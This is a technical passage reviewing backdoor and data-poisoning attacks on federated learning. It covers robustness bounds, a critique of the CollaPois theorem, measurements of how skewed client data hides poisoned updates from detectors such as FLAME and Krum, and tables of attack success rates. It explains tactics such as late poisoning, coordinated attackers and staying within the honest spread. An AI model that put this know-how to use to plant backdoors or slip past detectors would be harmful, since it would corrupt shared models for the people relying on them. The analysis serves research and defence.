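In another experiment, malicious clients copied an honest client's updates. With 5 of 25 clients malicious, Krum reached 90.4% accuracy on IID data but 37.3% on non-IID data. Averaging lost half a percentage point. No score based on the update alone can distinguish a copy from the original. This attack reduces accuracy rather than planting a backdoor, but it shows how much harm an update can do without looking unusual.

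Bucketing, the proposed remedy, randomly groups the updates, averages each group and applies the robust rule to the averages. Using groups of two halves the variance among honest inputs, but one malicious client can then contaminate a whole group's average. In the copying experiment, bucketing raised Krum's accuracy on non-IID data from 37.3% to 53.2%.

Bucketing makes the rule's output more representative, but it doesn't make the attacker easier to find. In the detection example with a spread of 3, averaging a poisoned update with an honest one halves the shift to 2 but reduces the spread only to 2.1. A cut-off at two standard deviations would then catch about 15% of contaminated groups, compared with 25% of individual poisoned updates.

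### How many malicious clients a server can tolerate

The limit ζ² must hold for every possible model, which is often unrealistic because clients can disagree more as the model gets further from a good solution. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, therefore use a more flexible condition. Let H be the set of honest clients, ∇Lᵢ(θ) the gradient of client i for a model θ, and ∇L_H(θ) the average honest gradient. The condition, called (G, B)-gradient dissimilarity, is that for every θ

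(1/|H|) · Σ ‖∇Lᵢ(θ) − ∇L_H(θ)‖² ≤ G² + B² · ‖∇L_H(θ)‖²

The sum runs over the honest clients. G limits how much their gradients can differ at the best model, where their average gradient is zero. B limits how fast these differences can grow as the average gradient grows.

*Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (2026) shows both effects in an example with two honest clients and one parameter, x. The clients' gradients are (μ + d)x + e and (μ − d)x − e, so the average is μx and each gradient differs from it by dx + e. At x = 0, the average is zero but each gradient still differs from it by e, which G must account for. Far from zero, the difference grows in proportion to d, which B must account for.

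Allouah and colleagues proved that if f of n clients are malicious, no algorithm can guarantee a bounded error unless

f/n < 1/(2 + B²)

Below this limit, the excess honest loss in the worst case is still at least

(1/(8μ)) · f/(n − (2 + B²)f) · G²

The table gives the limit for several values of B. Its last column gives the middle factor of the error bound when 10% of clients are malicious, which shows how the guaranteed minimum error grows near the limit.

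| B | Malicious share must be below | Error factor with 10% malicious |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.125 |
| 1 | 33.3% | 0.143 |
| 1.41 | 25% | 0.167 |
| 2 | 16.7% | 0.25 |
| 2.5 | 12.1% | 0.57 |
| 3 | 9.1% | unlimited |
| 5 | 3.7% | unlimited |
| 10 | 1.0% | unlimited |

A matching result in the other direction gives the same formula. A robust rule has coefficient κ if the squared distance between its output and the honest average is at most κ times the variance of the honest updates. The error from training with such a rule is guaranteed to be bounded if κB² < 1. The smallest possible κ is f/(n − 2f), and substituting it gives fB² < n − 2f, or equivalently f/n < 1/(2 + B²).

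Rules in use have weaker guarantees. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2026) lists the proven coefficients κ of several rules. With one malicious client in ten, the smallest possible κ is 0.125, which allows any B below 2.8. The coordinate-wise trimmed mean has a κ of 1.31, which allows B only up to 0.87. Krum's κ is always at least 6, so its guarantee requires B below 0.41. These rules may tolerate a larger B in practice, but the proofs don't cover it.

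Experiments also show robust rules failing when well under 50% of clients are malicious. Allouah and colleagues trained a simple classifier on MNIST with ten honest clients, each of which held a single digit, and one to nine malicious clients. They averaged each update with its nearest neighbours, then applied one of four robust rules, including Krum and the trimmed mean. Training failed to converge under all four rules once more than a quarter of the clients were malicious. That would match B = 1.41, although the failures of these particular rules could be consistent with other values of B.

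The limit depends on how the clients' data differ. *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression* (Toso, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) studies regression in which clients' inputs have the same covariance but relate to the outputs differently. In the linear case, B² shrinks in proportion to 1/τ, where τ is the number of fresh examples each client uses per round, so the tolerable share approaches one half as τ grows. G remains because the best model still differs between clients.

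When clients differ in their label proportions, reweighting the loss is another way around the limit. In *A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity* (2025), clients weight the classes in their loss to match a common target mix. If their images of each class come from the same distribution, as in a Dirichlet partition, the honest clients' gradients become more alike as the amount of data grows. But a client without any cat pictures can't give cats more weight, so this approach would help little in strongly skewed partitions, where each class is missing from many clients.

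The bounds also assume that malicious clients can send any update, whereas an attacker who only poisons data is more restricted. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2024) proves that when malicious clients can change only their labels and clients' data differ enough, plain averaging has an error within a constant factor of the best possible. In that setting, discarding unusual updates may do more harm by excluding honest clients than good by stopping the attack.

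### Why these bounds don't predict attack success

All of these results concern the honest clients' training loss or its gradient. A backdoored model can match a clean model's loss on the honest clients' training data and still have an ASR of 100%. A malicious client could also ruin the model's accuracy without planting a backdoor. The size of the Byzantine error therefore doesn't show whether the ASR is high.

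The difference is especially clear for models flexible enough to fit every honest client's data. Karimireddy and colleagues show that such models can avoid their lower bound. At the best model, every honest gradient is zero, so G is zero too. As training approaches that point, honest gradients become more alike and an attempt to disrupt training stands out more. But a flexible model may be able to fit both the honest data and a backdoor, so reaching the lowest possible honest loss doesn't determine whether the server's final model contains the backdoor. Karimireddy and colleagues say they focus on overall accuracy, and they treat defence against targeted backdoors as an open problem.

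The argument about identical updates carries over to backdoors. If an honest client with rare data could have sent the same update as a malicious one, no rule that uses only the updates can accept the first and reject the second. The theorems don't establish whether an update that plants an effective backdoor can match one that an honest client could have sent.

### The CollaPois theorem

Lai and colleagues do offer a theorem specifically about backdoors. It gives the minimum share of malicious clients needed to move the model towards the attacker's backdoored model in one round, and it implies that fewer are needed when honest updates are more scattered. With C malicious clients out of N, the bound is

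C/N ≥ (2 − σ² − φ²) / (a + b + 2 − σ² − φ²)

Here φ is the mean angle, in radians, between an honest update and the combined malicious update, and σ is the standard deviation of that angle. The malicious clients scale their updates by random factors between a and b. I set a = b = 1 below, which means no scaling.

The proof assumes that all updates have the same length and that honest updates work against the malicious ones. It subtracts the sum of cos β over the honest clients from the total malicious pull and requires the result to be at least zero, where β is the angle of each client's update. This subtraction only makes sense if β is measured from the direction opposite the attack, but the theorem measures it from the malicious direction. Taken literally, the theorem's definition would mean that half the clients must be malicious even when every honest update already points in the malicious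 direction. The comparison below uses the definition that fits the proof.

To get a simple formula, the proof replaces cos β with 1 − β²/2. This is accurate for small angles but not near 90 degrees, where the cosine is 0 and the approximation gives −0.23. The approximation is unnecessary because the theorem assumes that the angles follow a normal distribution, for which the average cosine is exactly e^(−σ²/2) · cos φ. The table compares the results for σ = 0, when all honest clients have the same angle.

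| Angle | Minimum malicious share, theorem | Minimum malicious share, exact cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 30° | 46.3% | 46.4% |
| 60° | 31.1% | 33.3% |
| 70° | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| 80° | 2.5% | 14.8% |
| 85° | −11.2% | 8.0% |
| 90° | −30.5% | 0% |

The theorem's lower bound on the number of malicious clients becomes negative once φ² + σ² exceeds 2, which happens at 81 degrees if σ is zero. Every attack satisfies a negative minimum, so the bound is then uninformative. Just below that angle, the formula understates the number of malicious clients required, and at 80 degrees the exact cosine gives a number six times as large.

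After the correction, the required share still falls as the angle approaches 90 degrees. But when honest updates are at right angles to the attack, they don't counteract it on average, so even one malicious client can move the model slightly in the attack's direction. This doesn't mean that the backdoor works, or that it will last through the next round.

The theorem also doesn't explain why the attack succeeded in experiments. Lai and colleagues used at most 1% malicious clients, which they acknowledge is fewer than their theorem requires. With the exact cosine, 1% would be enough only at an angle of at least 89.4 degrees. The attack could have succeeded through repeated small movements over many rounds, or because honest updates didn't oppose it, but the proof covers neither possibility.

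### Reasons to expect the opposite effect

Uneven data can also make the backdoor harder to learn. If malicious clients receive their data in the same way as everyone else, they too are affected by the overfitting that Zawad and colleagues describe, in which strong local features drown out the trigger.

A malicious client with few classes also has fewer kinds of picture for teaching the model the trigger. Suppose there are ten classes and the attacker has pictures from only two of the nine non-target classes. If the trigger works perfectly on those two but doesn't generalise to the other seven, the ASR is 22% on a balanced test set. A trigger that generalises well would avoid this problem, so the size of the effect should depend on the trigger and the model.

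Zawad and colleagues found that attacks tended to work better when the malicious clients' class mix was closer to the overall mix. They measured the difference with the chi-squared distance, which is

χ² = Σ (Oᵢ − Eᵢ)² / Eᵢ

where Oᵢ is the frequency of class i in the malicious data and Eᵢ its frequency in the whole training set. If these are proportions and ten classes are equally common overall, the distance equals ten times the sum of the squared malicious proportions, minus 1. A client with two equally common classes therefore has a distance of 4, and a client with all ten has 0.

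In experiments with Dirichlet partitions, the expected distance at α = 0.5 is 6 in Dir(αp) and 1.5 in the symmetric form. If the malicious clients are chosen at random from the partition, lowering α changes their data as well as the honest clients' data. ASR could then fall because the attackers had worse training data, even if the honest clients had become easier to influence. An experiment could separate these effects by keeping the malicious clients' data fixed while varying the honest clients' data.

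Later honest training may also erase the backdoor. Suppose each round without a malicious client removes 10% of the backdoor's strength. After 20 such rounds, 12% would remain. Uneven data could speed up this forgetting if honest updates make large changes to the parts of the model that the backdoor uses, or slow it down if those updates cancel each other out. In the averaging example, the honest movement fell to 53% of its original length. If forgetting slowed by the same proportion, each round would remove only 5.3%, and 34% would remain after 20 rounds.

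Some evidence suggests that the time between attacks matters. Zawad and colleagues made clients wait before the server could select them again. On FEMNIST, the attack success rate fell from 87% with a minimum wait of 10 rounds to 16% with a minimum of 20. But their standard setup selected 17 of 179 clients per round, so it would run out of eligible clients after about ten rounds. The longer wait must therefore have required some other change, such as selecting fewer clients per round, which could also have affected the result.

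*Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack by the distance between the average honest update and the average malicious one. A server can detect or limit an attack when this distance is large, and further training on a small set of clean data can remove the backdoor when it is small. An attack at an intermediate distance may survive both defences.

Their definition assumes that all clients' ordinary data come from the same distribution, but the detection example suggests what could happen otherwise. Suppose clean training removes any backdoor with a shift below 3. If the spread among honest clients is 1, the detection cut-off is 2, so the two defences overlap for shifts between 2 and 3. If the spread is 3, the cut-off rises to 6, and attacks with shifts between 3 and 6 are too strong for clean training to remove and usually too weak for the server to detect.

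## Measurements of how far poisoned and honest updates overlap

Studies find that honest updates spread out as clients' data become less alike. This makes poisoned updates harder to detect only if they stay within the wider spread. Whether they do depends on the attack and on which property of the updates the server compares.

### How far each client moves from the shared model

Zawad and colleagues compared honest and malicious clients on three datasets. FEMNIST has 62 classes, and they used 179 clients with 17 selected per round. Sent140 contains tweets labelled positive or negative, with 50 clients and ten selected per round. They also divided CIFAR-10 among 200 clients and selected 20 per round. To vary the label skew, they capped the number of classes a client could hold and converted the cap into a Heterogeneity Index:

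HI = 1 − (c − 1)/(C − 1)

In this index, c is the maximum number of classes a client may hold and C is the number of classes in the dataset. On CIFAR-10, the index is 0 if clients may hold all ten classes, 0.67 if they may hold at most four, and 1 if each client has a single class. The index ignores class proportions, so a client with 99% cats and a few images from every other class still counts as 0. Sent140 has only two classes, so its index can only be 0 or 1.

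In experiments by Zawad and colleagues, half of the clients in each round were malicious. For each client, the researchers measured the cosine similarity between the weights of its last layer, which computes class scores from the network's internal features, and those of the previous global model. As data skew increased, honest clients became less similar to the global model, and sometimes less similar than the malicious clients. The pattern was the same when the researchers created the skew by Gaussian sampling.

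This cosine mostly measures how far a client moved, because the client's new weights are the old weights w plus its update Δ. If Δ is at right angles to w and r times as long, the cosine is 1/√(1 + r²), which is 0.89 for r = 0.5. A client that moved equally far in the opposite direction would also score 0.89. The result therefore shows that honest clients with skewed data sometimes changed their last layer more than malicious clients did, but the two groups may have changed it in different directions.

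The large share of attackers may also have made the malicious clients look more like honest ones. Once the global model has learned a backdoor, a malicious client can fit its triggered examples with a smaller change to the model. A lone attacker introducing a new backdoor would probably have to change the model more.

### Angles between clients

Lai and colleagues measured the angles between updates on FEMNIST, with 3,400 clients and values of α from 100 down to 0.01. The angles between pairs of honest updates widened as α fell. The mean and spread of these angles stayed fairly constant throughout training.

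Honest updates can't all point away from one another, however. The average cosine between pairs of n updates is never below −1/(n − 1). For the 34 or so clients that take part in a round here, that limit is −0.03, which corresponds to an angle of about 92 degrees if all pairs are equally far apart. Very uneven data can push honest updates to roughly right angles with one another, but not much further. A malicious update at right angles to all the honest ones is conspicuous if honest pairs are normally 50 degrees apart, but if they are also at right angles, it looks like an update from one more client with unusual data.

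Updates from malicious clients that only poisoned their training data scattered about as much as honest updates. This scatter may make each malicious update less conspicuous, but it also makes the malicious updates partly cancel each other. Skew therefore doesn't favour every attacker, even before considering whether the model learns the trigger. In CollaPois, the malicious updates stay aligned while the honest ones scatter.

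Such alignment could also expose the attack. All malicious clients in a round start from the same global model and aim at the same backdoored one, so their updates are exactly parallel, even if they are scaled by different positive factors. Two parallel updates would stand out clearly among honest updates at right angles to one another, but the server would rarely receive two in the same round. If 1% of the 3,400 clients are malicious and the server selects each client with a probability of 1%, only about 4.5% of rounds include at least two malicious clients.

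Lai and colleagues compared malicious and honest updates by their angles to a background sample of updates. They found no statistically significant difference in the means, variances or distributions of these angles. A rule that rejects any update more than three standard deviations from the mean had only a 3.5% chance of rejecting a malicious one. That detection rate is low, but it is higher than the 0.27% of values that fall that far out in a normal distribution. The lack of a significant difference also doesn't prove that the two groups are the same, especially when there are few malicious updates to compare.

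### Why an outlier may be an honest client

In *BoBa*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024) assume that honest updates vary widely. They illustrate this with a diagram but don't report the variance. An outlier detector flags updates that are far from the rest, whether the distance comes from the client's data, an attack, or both. BoBa therefore estimates each client's mix of classes and compares clients that have classes in common.

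Their tests without an attacker give some indication of how much outlier detection reduces accuracy. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 71.1% with plain averaging and 69.1% with Krum. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, it was 91.1% with averaging and 89.0% with a defence called CONTRA. These losses are much smaller than those Karimireddy and colleagues found for Krum on non-IID data.

The mild partition may explain the difference. By default, Wang and colleagues divide 60% of the images evenly among 50 clients. They sort the other 40% by class, cut them into 1,000 shards and give each client 20. If they assign the shards at random, a client has about 9.3 effective classes out of ten. Every client has dozens of images of every class from the even portion, so the test doesn't cover a client that holds a class nobody else has.

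### What detectors accept and reject

Detection rates combine the effects of spread and shift, so they directly measure whether a particular rule can separate poisoned and honest updates. *Coward* tested FLAME, a defence that clusters updates, clips them and adds noise, against a single attacker with a fixed trigger. When the partition went from mild skew to α = 0.3, the share of malicious updates FLAME caught fell from above 95% to below 10% on both CIFAR-100 and EMNIST, another collection of handwritten characters.

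*MARS* (2025) tested defences against 3DFed, an attack in which malicious clients coordinate and adapt to the defence. FLAME's overall defence score was 86% at α = 10, which the study treats as IID, but only about 30% on the non-IID partitions. FLDetector, which predicts updates from past rounds, did worse on the IID data than on the non-IID data. *MARS* suggests that 3DFed alters its backdoored models less when data are IID. If so, changing α changed the malicious updates as well as the honest ones, and the fall in FLAME's score can't be attributed only to variance among honest updates.

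A detector can also catch most attackers by rejecting many honest clients. At α = 0.5, *FedSurrogate* found that FedGrad, FLAME and a version of Snowball generally had high detection rates, but rejected more than 31%, 48% and 87% of honest updates respectively. Against Neurotoxin, an attack designed to make backdoors last longer, FedGrad caught 1% of malicious updates and rejected 98% to 100% of honest ones on the two CIFAR datasets. Reversing its decisions would have classified almost every update correctly, so the two groups were clearly separable, but FedGrad labelled the malicious group as honest.

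*Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* reports how often three defences accepted poisoned and honest updates on unevenly divided CIFAR-10 data. The BC-Layers attack concentrates the backdoor in a few layers, the LGA attack aligns each layer's changes with honest ones, and the DBA attack divides the trigger among several clients. The AlignIns defence examines the direction of updates.

| Defence | Attack | Malicious updates accepted | Honest updates accepted |
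|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | BC-Layers | 57% | 49% |
| AlignIns | LGA | 54% | 35% |
| AlignIns | DBA | 19% | 46% |
| AlignIns | 3DFed | 28% | 48% |
| FLAME | LGA | 50% | 74% |
| FLAME | DBA | 16% | 82% |
| FLAME | 3DFed | 20% | 81% |

Multi-Krum was more likely to accept a malicious update than an honest one, and so was AlignIns against LGA. Multi-Krum apparently kept five updates every round, since its acceptance rates add up to five across the nine honest updates and one malicious update. Choosing five at random would also have rejected half of the honest updates, so Multi-Krum's high rejection rate doesn't by itself show that uneven data caused it to reject them.

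Measuring how much skew adds to false alarms therefore requires a comparison with IID data. *Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis* (2025) reports that a detector called Spectral wrongly flagged 23.2% of honest clients on IID data and 25% on non-IID data, so nearly all of its false alarms would have occurred without any skew. Spectral flags every client whose reconstruction error is above the average, which nearly always includes some honest clients.

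### Honest clients that the server keeps rejecting

In one experiment at α = 0.3, FedMAST wrongly rejected updates from five honest clients 83% of the time, compared with 19% for the other honest clients. When the server selected these five clients, it therefore used their updates about a fifth as often as the others'.

These clients didn't have unusually skewed labels. Their most common class made up 43.3% of their data on average, compared with 45.9% across all clients, and the evenness of their class mixes was also typical. Something else about their data or training must have made them look suspicious.

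*Coward* examined 100 clients on CIFAR-10 at α = 0.3 and found that some honest clients had large, highly skewed datasets, while the malicious client's dataset was ordinary in both size and skew. Honest clients with longer and more variable gradients were also more likely to be misjudged as malicious. A client with more images takes more training steps in each pass through its data, which can produce a longer update. Dirichlet partitioning often varies the amount of data each client holds as well as its class mix, so differences in dataset size may partly explain these false alarms.

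Repeated rejection barely affected FedMAST's main-task accuracy, which was 95.7% before the attack began and 95.3% in the final round. But this experiment can't show the full effect of losing a client with rare data, because in a Dirichlet partition of CIFAR-10 the model can usually learn the same things from other clients. It couldn't do so if the rejected client were a hospital with the only scans of a rare disease.

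Overall accuracy would also hide much of the harm from wrongly rejecting clients. If a model for 62 equally common characters went from 90% to 40% accuracy on one of them, its overall accuracy would fall by only 0.8 percentage points. A study of wrongful rejection should therefore report accuracy separately for the rejected clients and for the classes that few clients hold.

### What overlap in one measurement can show

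When poisoned and honest updates overlap completely in length, a cut-off on length cannot separate them, but other measurements may. In FedMAST's results, the measurements that worked depended on the attack. Its spectral score, which tracks how the structure of a client's weight matrices changes across the rounds the client joins, flagged 89% of LGA updates, while none of its other scores flagged more than 1.8%. Against 3DFed, the spectral score flagged nothing, but the scores based on update structure and past behaviour flagged every malicious update.

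Adding a measurement can improve detection without causing more false alarms. Without the spectral score, FedMAST caught 30% of LGA updates and wrongly rejected 25% of honest ones. With the score, it caught 99.7% of LGA updates and wrongly rejected 23% of honest ones.

Two measurements can also reveal an attack together when neither does so alone. Suppose honest updates have a length between 1 and 3 in the last layer, and always twice that length in the rest of the network. A malicious update with a length of 3 in the last layer and 2 elsewhere is within the honest range on both measurements, but an honest update with a length of 3 in the last layer would have a length of 6 elsewhere. FedMAST uses several such pairs. Removing them reduced detection of one attack from 99% to 92% and increased false alarms from 18% to 22%.

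Plots that combine many rounds can show more overlap than the server would find when comparing updates within a single round. Suppose honest updates have length 10 early in training and length 1 later, and malicious updates are always twice as long as honest ones from the same round. In the combined data, a late malicious update of length 2 lies within the honest range of 1 to 10, even though it is twice as long as every honest update in its own round. *Coward* averages each client's gradient lengths over rounds, so its finding that the malicious client looked ordinary doesn't rule out differences within individual rounds.

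A server can also test how clients respond to a change in the model. In *Coward*, the server adds a harmless backdoor to the global model as a watermark and checks whether it survives each client's training. Learning the attacker's backdoor tends to erase the watermark, while ordinary training mostly preserves it. This test caught more than 95% of malicious updates at every level of skew in the main comparison, with false alarms below 10.5%. At α = 0.3, FLAME missed over 90% of malicious updates from the same attack on two of the datasets.

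## Attack success rates when the server only averages

A server that only averages never rejects a malicious client, so uneven data can affect a backdoor only through what the shared model learns. Most experiments with such servers have found that backdoors work less well when client data is uneven. The effect is often small and depends a lot on what data the attackers hold.

Zawad and colleagues found that attack success rates fell on three datasets as client data became more skewed. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2022), in *FLIP*, also found a decrease when they ran an attack without their proposed defence. Wen, Geiping and colleagues (2022), who designed an attack to survive later honest training in *Thinking Two Moves Ahead*, found a decrease too. Hao, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Target Federated Backdoor Attack Based on Feature Aggregation*, found that success rates rose with skew.

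| Study | Dataset | Malicious clients | Change in skew | ASR, more even data | ASR, more uneven data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zawad and colleagues | FEMNIST, Sent140, CIFAR-10 | Half of each round | No class limit to one class per client | Higher median | Lower median, wider spread |
| Zhang and colleagues | MNIST | 4 of 10 per round | α = 2.0 to α = 0.2 | 93.25% | 75.97% |
| Wen and colleagues, ordinary attack | CIFAR-10 | 1 client, in 100 of the first 500 rounds | IID to α = 1 | 59.41% | 47.55% |
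| Wen and colleagues, their own attack | CIFAR-10 | 1 client, in 100 of the first 500 rounds | IID to α = 1 | 80.61% | 73.75% |
| Hao and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 30 of 100 | IID to α = 0.5 | 88.83% | 93.69% |

The server in the experiments by Wen and colleagues uses norm clipping as well as averaging, but it never rejects a client.

### Three studies in which uneven data weakened the attack

For each limit on the number of classes per client, Zawad and colleagues ran the experiment ten times and gave the malicious clients a different mix of data each time. As the limit tightened, the median ASR fell and the ten results spread further apart. The paper reports these results only as box plots, which show the direction of the change but not its exact size.

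Half of the clients in every round were malicious, so the attackers could gain little or no extra influence when skew made the honest updates more scattered. Making the malicious updates five or ten times as large also raised the attack success rate only slightly, and reduced main-task accuracy. The experiment therefore mainly tests whether skew makes the trigger harder to learn, and can't show whether skew gives a small minority of attackers more influence.

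Zawad and colleagues write that they also varied skew with Gaussian and Dirichlet sampling and refer to the appendix for the results, but the appendix has only the Gaussian runs. In those runs, the ASR again fell as the clients became more skewed. Without the Dirichlet runs, readers cannot compare their result with other studies at the same α.

Zhang and colleagues attacked a model that had already converged on MNIST. By default, four of the ten clients in a round were malicious, and in these runs each attacker took part only once. They report the following results without a defence:

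| α | ASR | Main-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 75.97% | 97.72% |
| 0.4 | 80.36% | 97.47% |
| 0.6 | 80.06% | 97.01% |
| 0.8 | 81.90% | 97.13% |
| 1.0 | 81.19% | 97.80% |
| 2.0 | 93.25% | 97.82% |

The ASR rose by less than one percentage point between α = 0.4 and α = 1.0, while 12 points of the total 17-point difference came between α = 1.0 and α = 2.0. If the partition follows a symmetric Dirichlet distribution, the average client has 3.6 effective classes at α = 0.4, 5.5 at α = 1.0 and 7 at α = 2.0. The number of effective classes therefore increases slightly more over the first step, even though the ASR changes much less.

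The attack may be sensitive to skew only when clients are fairly similar, or the partition at α = 2.0 may have been unusually easy to attack. Zhang and colleagues give a single figure for each α and no spread between runs. With about 9,000 triggered test images, the standard error is about 0.4 points, so sampling error doesn't explain the jump. A different random partition could easily change the result by more than that. Without the result at α = 2.0, the range is only 6 points.

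Wen and colleagues provide better evidence, because they averaged five runs of each experiment and tested two attacks under two schedules. In the ordinary attack, the malicious client trains on triggered examples and sends the largest update the server allows. In their own attack, the malicious client also simulates several rounds of honest training and looks for an update whose backdoor will survive them. The attacker took part either in consecutive rounds or in 100 rounds chosen at random from the first 500. The table gives the average ASR after the last attack.

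| Attack | Schedule | IID | α = 1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Consecutive rounds | 70.99% | 63.70% | −7.29 |
| Ordinary | Random rounds | 59.41% | 47.55% | −11.86 |
| Simulates honest training | Consecutive rounds | 77.82% | 68.04% | −9.78 |
| Simulates honest training | Random rounds | 80.61% | 73.75% | −6.86 |

The average attack success rate from the first attack onwards was also 5 to 10 points lower on uneven data in all four cases. In another experiment with random rounds, the attack grew weaker as α fell to 0.25, the lowest value tested.

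Under skew, the success rate of an attack that simulates other clients with the attacker's own data fell more than that of the ordinary attack in consecutive rounds, but less in random ones. It might be expected to fall more in both, since skew makes the attacker's data less like the other clients' data.

Norm clipping may explain part of the fall in attack success. If skew makes honest updates larger and the attacker's update is already at the clipping limit, the attacker contributes a smaller share of the total change to the model. Without clipping, the attacker could enlarge its update to maintain its share.

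### One attack that worked better on uneven data

Hao and colleagues used a different kind of trigger. Their attackers took a nearly finished global model and trained a faint, image-sized pattern for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, meant to make the model assign any image to that class. They combined the patterns from all malicious clients, added them to their training images and kept taking part in training.

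The average ASR over the ten target classes was 88.83% on IID data and 93.69% at α = 0.5, a gain of 4.86 points. It rose for nine classes and fell slightly for aircraft. Automobiles, with a rise of 13 points, and dogs, with a rise of 11, account for half of the total gain.

These triggers also work on models that were never trained on them. When Hao and colleagues added the patterns to test images for a clean model trained on IID clients, the ASR was 77.39%. Planting the backdoor raised it by only 11.44 points. They don't report the same test for a clean model trained on clients with uneven data. The gain of 4.86 points could therefore come from uneven data making a clean model more susceptible to the triggers, rather than from the model learning the backdoor better.

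Hao and colleagues suggest that the model became more vulnerable because training on uneven data was less stable and slightly less accurate. Main-task accuracy was 86.70% on the uneven data and 89.87% on IID data. But lower accuracy didn't make the model more vulnerable in another of their experiments. When they increased the number of clients from 100 to 1,000, main-task accuracy fell to 70.19%, and the ASR also fell, from 88.83% to 71.97%.

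### Attacks that still succeed on uneven data

Some attacks succeed on uneven data without necessarily benefiting from it. Fang and Chen (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning*, propose F3BA, an attack that changes a small share of the model's weights and adapts the trigger to them. They divided data at α = 1 for most tests of the attack's components, explaining that more even data would have made a high ASR easier to reach and so made different versions of the attack harder to compare. They evidently expected skew to hinder F3BA, in line with the studies that found a lower ASR on uneven data.

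In *Backdoor Attacks in Peer-to-Peer Federated Learning*, Syros, Yar and colleagues (2023) studied a system with no central server, in which each client averages its neighbours' updates into its own model. They found that models trained on non-IID data took longer to learn to classify clean images correctly, but the attack still caused a high level of misclassification. In their main experiments, 5% of the clients were malicious, and the attackers could choose well-connected positions in the network and enlarge their updates.

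Label skew could help such an attack when few honest clients hold the target class. Suppose 3 of 60 clients are malicious and α is 0.5 in Dir(αp), so that about 34% of honest clients, or about 19, hold any given class. If all three attackers label triggered images as the target class, they make up 13% of the clients that supply examples of it, but only 5% of all clients. In the symmetric form, about 52 honest clients hold the class, and the attackers' share is about 5.5%.

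But honest clients without the target class can also weaken the backdoor. On their data, any prediction of that class is an error, so their training makes the model less likely to predict it. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how often the server selects clients that hold the class and how much the trigger relies on features that ordinary images of the class share.

### How the attackers' own data affects the result

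In most of these experiments, skew changes the malicious clients' data along with the honest clients'. Zawad and colleagues isolated the effect of the malicious data by keeping the honest clients' data fixed and testing 25 different mixes of malicious data. The attack success rate varied considerably between mixes.

This may explain why the number of attackers mattered less than expected. When Zawad and colleagues varied the number of malicious clients and the total number of poisoned examples, neither had a consistent effect on the ASR. The same was true of two other attacks on image data. Once they also controlled how closely the malicious data matched the overall class mix, attacks with a close match often had a higher ASR than attacks with more poisoned examples.

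The same paper also tests what happens when attackers try to copy the overall class mix but have false information about it. It proposes giving attackers false information as a defence, but the test also shows how the attackers' data affects the attack. The distance in the table is the chi-squared distance between the false class mix and the true one.

| Distance | FEMNIST | CIFAR-10 | Sent140 |
|---|---|---|---|
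| 0 | 91% | 84% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 33% | 20% |
| 0.7 | 33% | 23% | 10% |
| 0.9 | 24% | 18% | 10% |

These are large drops for fairly small distances. If the distance compares proportions, 0.9 on CIFAR-10 corresponds to 5.3 effective classes out of ten. On Sent140, a distance of 0.5 means about 85% of the malicious data belongs to one of the two classes, assuming the classes are equally common overall. A randomly chosen client in a symmetric Dirichlet partition with α = 0.5 has an expected distance of 1.5 on CIFAR-10, well beyond the range in the table.

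Zhang and colleagues recorded an ASR of 76% at α = 0.2, although most attackers with ordinary clients' data would fail if every attack were this sensitive. One possible reason is that several malicious clients together can hold more representative data than any one of them. If m clients have independent class mixes and equal amounts of data, the expected distance for their pooled data is 1/m times that for a single client.

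The table shows the results of this formula for three of the experiments, assuming a symmetric Dirichlet distribution over ten classes and attackers who hold ordinary clients' data.

| Experiment | Malicious clients | Expected distance, one client | Expected distance, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hao and colleagues, α = 0.5 | 30 | 1.5 | 0.05 |
| Zhang and colleagues, α = 2.0 | 4 | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| Zhang and colleagues, α = 0.2 | 4 | 3.0 | 0.75 |
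| Wen and colleagues, α = 1 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

Wen and colleagues cite Hsu and colleagues for their partition. If they also used α as Hsu and colleagues did, their lone attacker's expected distance would be 4.5 instead of 0.82.

Together, the 30 attackers in the experiment by Hao and colleagues therefore had an almost representative dataset, even though each one's data was skewed. Since they combined their triggers, uneven data may have weakened their attack very little. A lone attacker can't offset its skewed data this way. This difference fits the rise in one study and the fall in the other, but the attacks differ in too many ways to be sure that the attackers' data is the reason.

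A real attacker may not be limited to the data on a device. It could add images from elsewhere, which would remove much of the disadvantage of skewed data. Experiments that restrict attackers to a random client's data may therefore overstate how much skew protects the model.

### Attacks designed for uneven data

Attackers can also adapt their training to clients with skewed data. On FEMNIST, Zawad and colleagues compared poisoning spread evenly over a client's local training with poisoning concentrated near the beginning, middle or end. With the same total amount of poisoned data, late poisoning worked best. They suggest that a client's model partly forgets the trigger if it then trains on ordinary data.

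Late poisoning also stayed more effective than evenly spread poisoning as skew increased, and the gap between them grew. The choice of attack rounds had comparatively little effect. Some of the drop in ASR on uneven data therefore comes from attackers using training methods poorly suited to that data, and a better-prepared attacker could avoid that part of the drop.

CollaPois, the attack by Lai and colleagues in which all malicious clients pull towards the same backdoored model, is designed to benefit from scattered honest updates. Its average ASR was 83.33% at α = 0.01, 80.00% at α = 1 and 79.89% at α = 100. The ASR rose by 3.44 points as α fell from 100 to 0.01, and all but 0.11 points of that rise came below α = 1.

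The direction agrees with the theorem behind CollaPois, which implies that attackers need fewer clients when honest updates are more scattered. But the attack succeeded about 80% of the time even at α = 100, where clients' data is nearly IID, so it didn't require uneven data. The attackers' coordination more likely explains most of its success, since coordination doesn't depend on how the honest clients' data is divided.

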